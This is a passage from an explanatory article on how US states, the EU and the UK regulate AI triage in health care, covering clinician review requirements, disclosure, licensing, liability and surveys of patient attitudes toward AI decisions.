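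The exemption has some justification. A doctor who carefully edits an AI's draft has arguably made the message their own, and patients might learn to ignore notices if every such message carried one. But 72% of American adults consider it extremely or very important that a provider tell them about using AI in their care, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026).

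Other states combine review and disclosure differently. The table compares AB 3030 with a Texas law that the AMA summarises and with AB 1979, a newer California bill, as amended through July 2026.

| | Must a clinician review the AI's work? | Must the patient know about the AI? | Standard for the clinician's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | No | Only if no licensed provider has reviewed the message | "Read and reviewed" |
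| Texas SB 1188 | Yes, all records created with AI for diagnosis or treatment advice | Yes | The Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records |
| California AB 1979 (bill) | Not expressly | Adds no new notice to AB 3030's | Clinicians keep the ability to use independent judgement |

The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) explains that earlier versions of AB 1979 required clinics to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on an AI's output. The July version instead requires "reasonable steps" to ensure that clinicians retain the ability to exercise independent judgement. A clinician can have that ability without ever using it, but a regulator could plausibly argue that a clinician with ten seconds per case does not have it. The new wording might therefore limit caseloads in a way that AB 3030 does not.

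The bill would also bar AI from independently performing any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals. This could prohibit escalation-only triage if advising a patient to stay at home counts as such a function. Opponents, including hospital groups and software companies, say the bill does not distinguish AI that informs a decision from AI that replaces one.

Health insurance laws can also require a clinician's approval without ensuring a careful review. Holland & Knight (2026) describe a Georgia law that forbids insurers to deny claims using AI unless a licensed provider reviews and approves the denial. Cigna's doctors, for example, spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial they approved.

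### Licensing the AI instead

Iowa is instead considering a bill to license AI that diagnoses, treats or prescribes without human supervision, according to Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026). Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* (2026) would create a "board of autonomous medical practice" to oversee such AI. A lobbyist for independent physicians in Iowa objected that the existing licensing boards already have rules that evolve with medicine. Idaho has a similar bill, and Texas and Wyoming, like Utah, are waiving some existing rules for AI.

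Licensing has a clear advantage over a loose requirement for review because the regulator cannot rely on a clinician's signature and has to examine the AI itself. Whether that makes patients safer depends on the examination. A board that relied on exam questions or tidy written cases would learn little about how the AI performs when patients leave out important facts.

The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for states, proposes two-year provisional licences and would protect companies in the trial programme from some liability if they substantially comply with its rules. This could encourage companies to test useful systems, but it would weaken their financial reason to prevent harm when the least is known about the systems' error rates. A state that offers such protection should at least require the company to publish its missed emergencies and compensate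 injured patients in some other way.

### The European Union's duty of effective oversight

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring real review. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

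These duties would make a ten-second review hard to defend, but they do not set a minimum rate at which reviewers must catch errors. Awareness alone is also a weak safeguard, since faulty advice misled even the trained physicians in Qazi's trial. A regulator enforcing Article 14 in triage would do better to ask for planted-error test results than for training certificates.

AI triage can count as high-risk under the Act in two ways. The Act lists emergency healthcare patient triage as a high-risk use. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. EU device law puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions in that category. A chatbot that handles mainly rashes and coughs might not be an emergency triage system, but it would probably still be high-risk as a medical device.

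The duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as emergency triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. A service that fits both descriptions should probably plan for the earlier date.

European data protection law limits when software alone can make decisions that significantly affect someone. Under official guidelines from 2018, a company cannot avoid these limits with token human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. This is one of the few rules that directly address token review.

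### Device rules and safety cases in the United Kingdom

In Great Britain, triage software for patients generally counts as a medical device under regulations from 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces. The regulations derive from older EU law and have allowed many symptom checkers into the lowest risk class, where manufacturers themselves declare that their products comply. The government said in 2022 it planned to move more software into higher classes, which require outside assessment.

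The NHS in England adds two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 for organisations that use them, such as general practices. The manufacturer and the organisation must each appoint a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician, keep a log of hazards, and write a safety case explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

A named clinician is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Suppose a practice lists "the AI tells a patient with a heart attack to rest" as a hazard and "a GP reviews the advice" as the control. The safety case must then give reasons to believe that the control works. Evidence that GPs catch only a third of planted errors would seriously weaken it. However, the standards do not require a test with planted errors, and a small practice may lack both the time and the expertise to challenge a supplier's claims, so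 the quality of safety cases could vary greatly.

### Who is liable for wrong advice

If a clinician approves wrong advice and the patient is harmed, liability for negligence generally depends on whether a reasonably careful clinician would have approved it. The employer is usually also liable for its staff's negligence. The AI's involvement is a weak defence, since the clinician's job was to check the AI. A log showing that the clinician approved the case after ten seconds would be strong evidence for the patient.

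The AI's developer may also be liable, but American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product under product liability law. The developer can argue that the clinician had the final say, so adding a clinician reviewer can move legal risk from the developer to the reviewer.

If no clinician saw the advice, the patient has to show that the organisation designed or ran the service negligently, or that the software was defective. The escalation threshold, response times and monitoring records would then be central to the case. The patient would also have to show that earlier care would have made a difference, which the coroner in Richard Moss's case could not establish. New EU rules make some of these claims easier for products sold from December 9, 2026. They treat software as a product and let courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to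 prove one.

Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, reports that liability for AI errors remains largely unaddressed in the United States. McGuireWoods advises health care providers to define which actions the AI may take alone, document how clinicians oversee it, and check their malpractice insurance and supplier contracts. Ordinary malpractice policies cover clinicians' work, so it may be unclear whether they cover advice that software gave a patient without a clinician. Politico reported in January 2026 that Doctronic had obtained a malpractice policy covering its AI. Such a policy could help an injured patient get compensation, but it does not show that the AI is safe, and insurers have few past claims on which to base its price.

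The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people who supervise automated systems often take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. She compares them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that they protect the technology and its makers rather than the driver.

In the invented service, this could happen to a conscientious physician. Someone who reviews 100 non-escalated cases a day, 240 days a year, will encounter about 14 missed emergencies. If this physician catches a third of them, as in the experiment with AI-drafted replies, more than nine patients a year will receive dangerous advice with the physician's signature on it. Managers chose the caseload and engineers chose what the screen displays, and the physician may never learn about most of these cases.

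Removing physicians' liability altogether would go too far, because liability gives them a reason to review carefully and to refuse an impossible workload. It would be fairer to hold them responsible for careless decisions, and the organisation responsible for errors that a competent reviewer would often miss under the conditions it set.

### How much physician involvement people want

The AMA insists that physicians must remain in the loop. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Owens that medicine is more than tasks such as diagnostic tests, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. The association's August 2026 framework lists human connection, clinical judgement and responsible use of technology as lasting duties of physicians. In its October framework, the association is more open to AI gaining clinical authority through evidence.

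Doctors have a professional interest in this position, but there are good arguments for it. A physician can examine the patient, notice what the patient did not mention and take responsibility for what happens next. These arguments apply much more strongly to a physician who meets the patient than to one who only approves a summary.

An opinion piece in *JAMA*, co-written by the former White House adviser Ezekiel Emanuel, takes the opposite view. Owens reports that the piece predicts superior autonomous AI will be ready for some, perhaps many, medical workflows by 2030, and warns that human involvement may worsen results and that physicians could lose skills by relying on AI. Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, imagines each doctor managing thousands more patients once AI takes over routine tasks. Landi (2026) reports that the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said AI can give patients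 a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". A McKinsey report that same week claimed that AI could already perform 16% to 22% of American outpatient care.

Kennedy's remark is about second opinions, which a patient can compare with a doctor's. Even if he is right, his remark doesn't show that AI should give the only opinion. The *JAMA* argument is more serious, and it has some support from experiments in which an AI alone beat physicians who were using it. But those experiments mostly measured diagnosis from complete written cases. In the study of Medicaid patients' own messages, no tool or combination of tools met the researchers' minimum for triage without a physician.

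Patients seem open to AI making medical decisions if a doctor can overrule it. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) describes two surveys that the West Health-Gallup Center published in November 2026, one of 5,330 American adults and one of 1,007 clinicians. Among the adults, 56% would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could change or override them. Only 9% would want AI to make medical decisions without a doctor's review. Doctors underestimated how comfortable patients would be, as just 36% thought most of their patients would accept AI decisions that a doctor could change or override.

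| | AI decides, doctor can override | Doctor decides with AI's help | No doctor involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing medical images | 53% | 52% | 13% |
| Decisions about medication | 49% | 45% | 11% |

Survey respondents were about as comfortable with an AI that a doctor could overrule as with a doctor who used AI. They probably imagined a doctor who was paying attention, but a doctor who can overrule the AI may never look at the case. Almost the same wording as the survey question could describe a service where doctors see only escalated cases. A better question would include how many cases the doctor reviews per hour and how many of the AI's errors the doctor catches.

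People's stated views on AI in health care also differ from how they use it. Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026) found that support for AI in health care fell from 52% of adults in 2024 to 42% in 2026, yet 51% in the same survey said they had relied on AI for an important health decision without consulting a medical professional.
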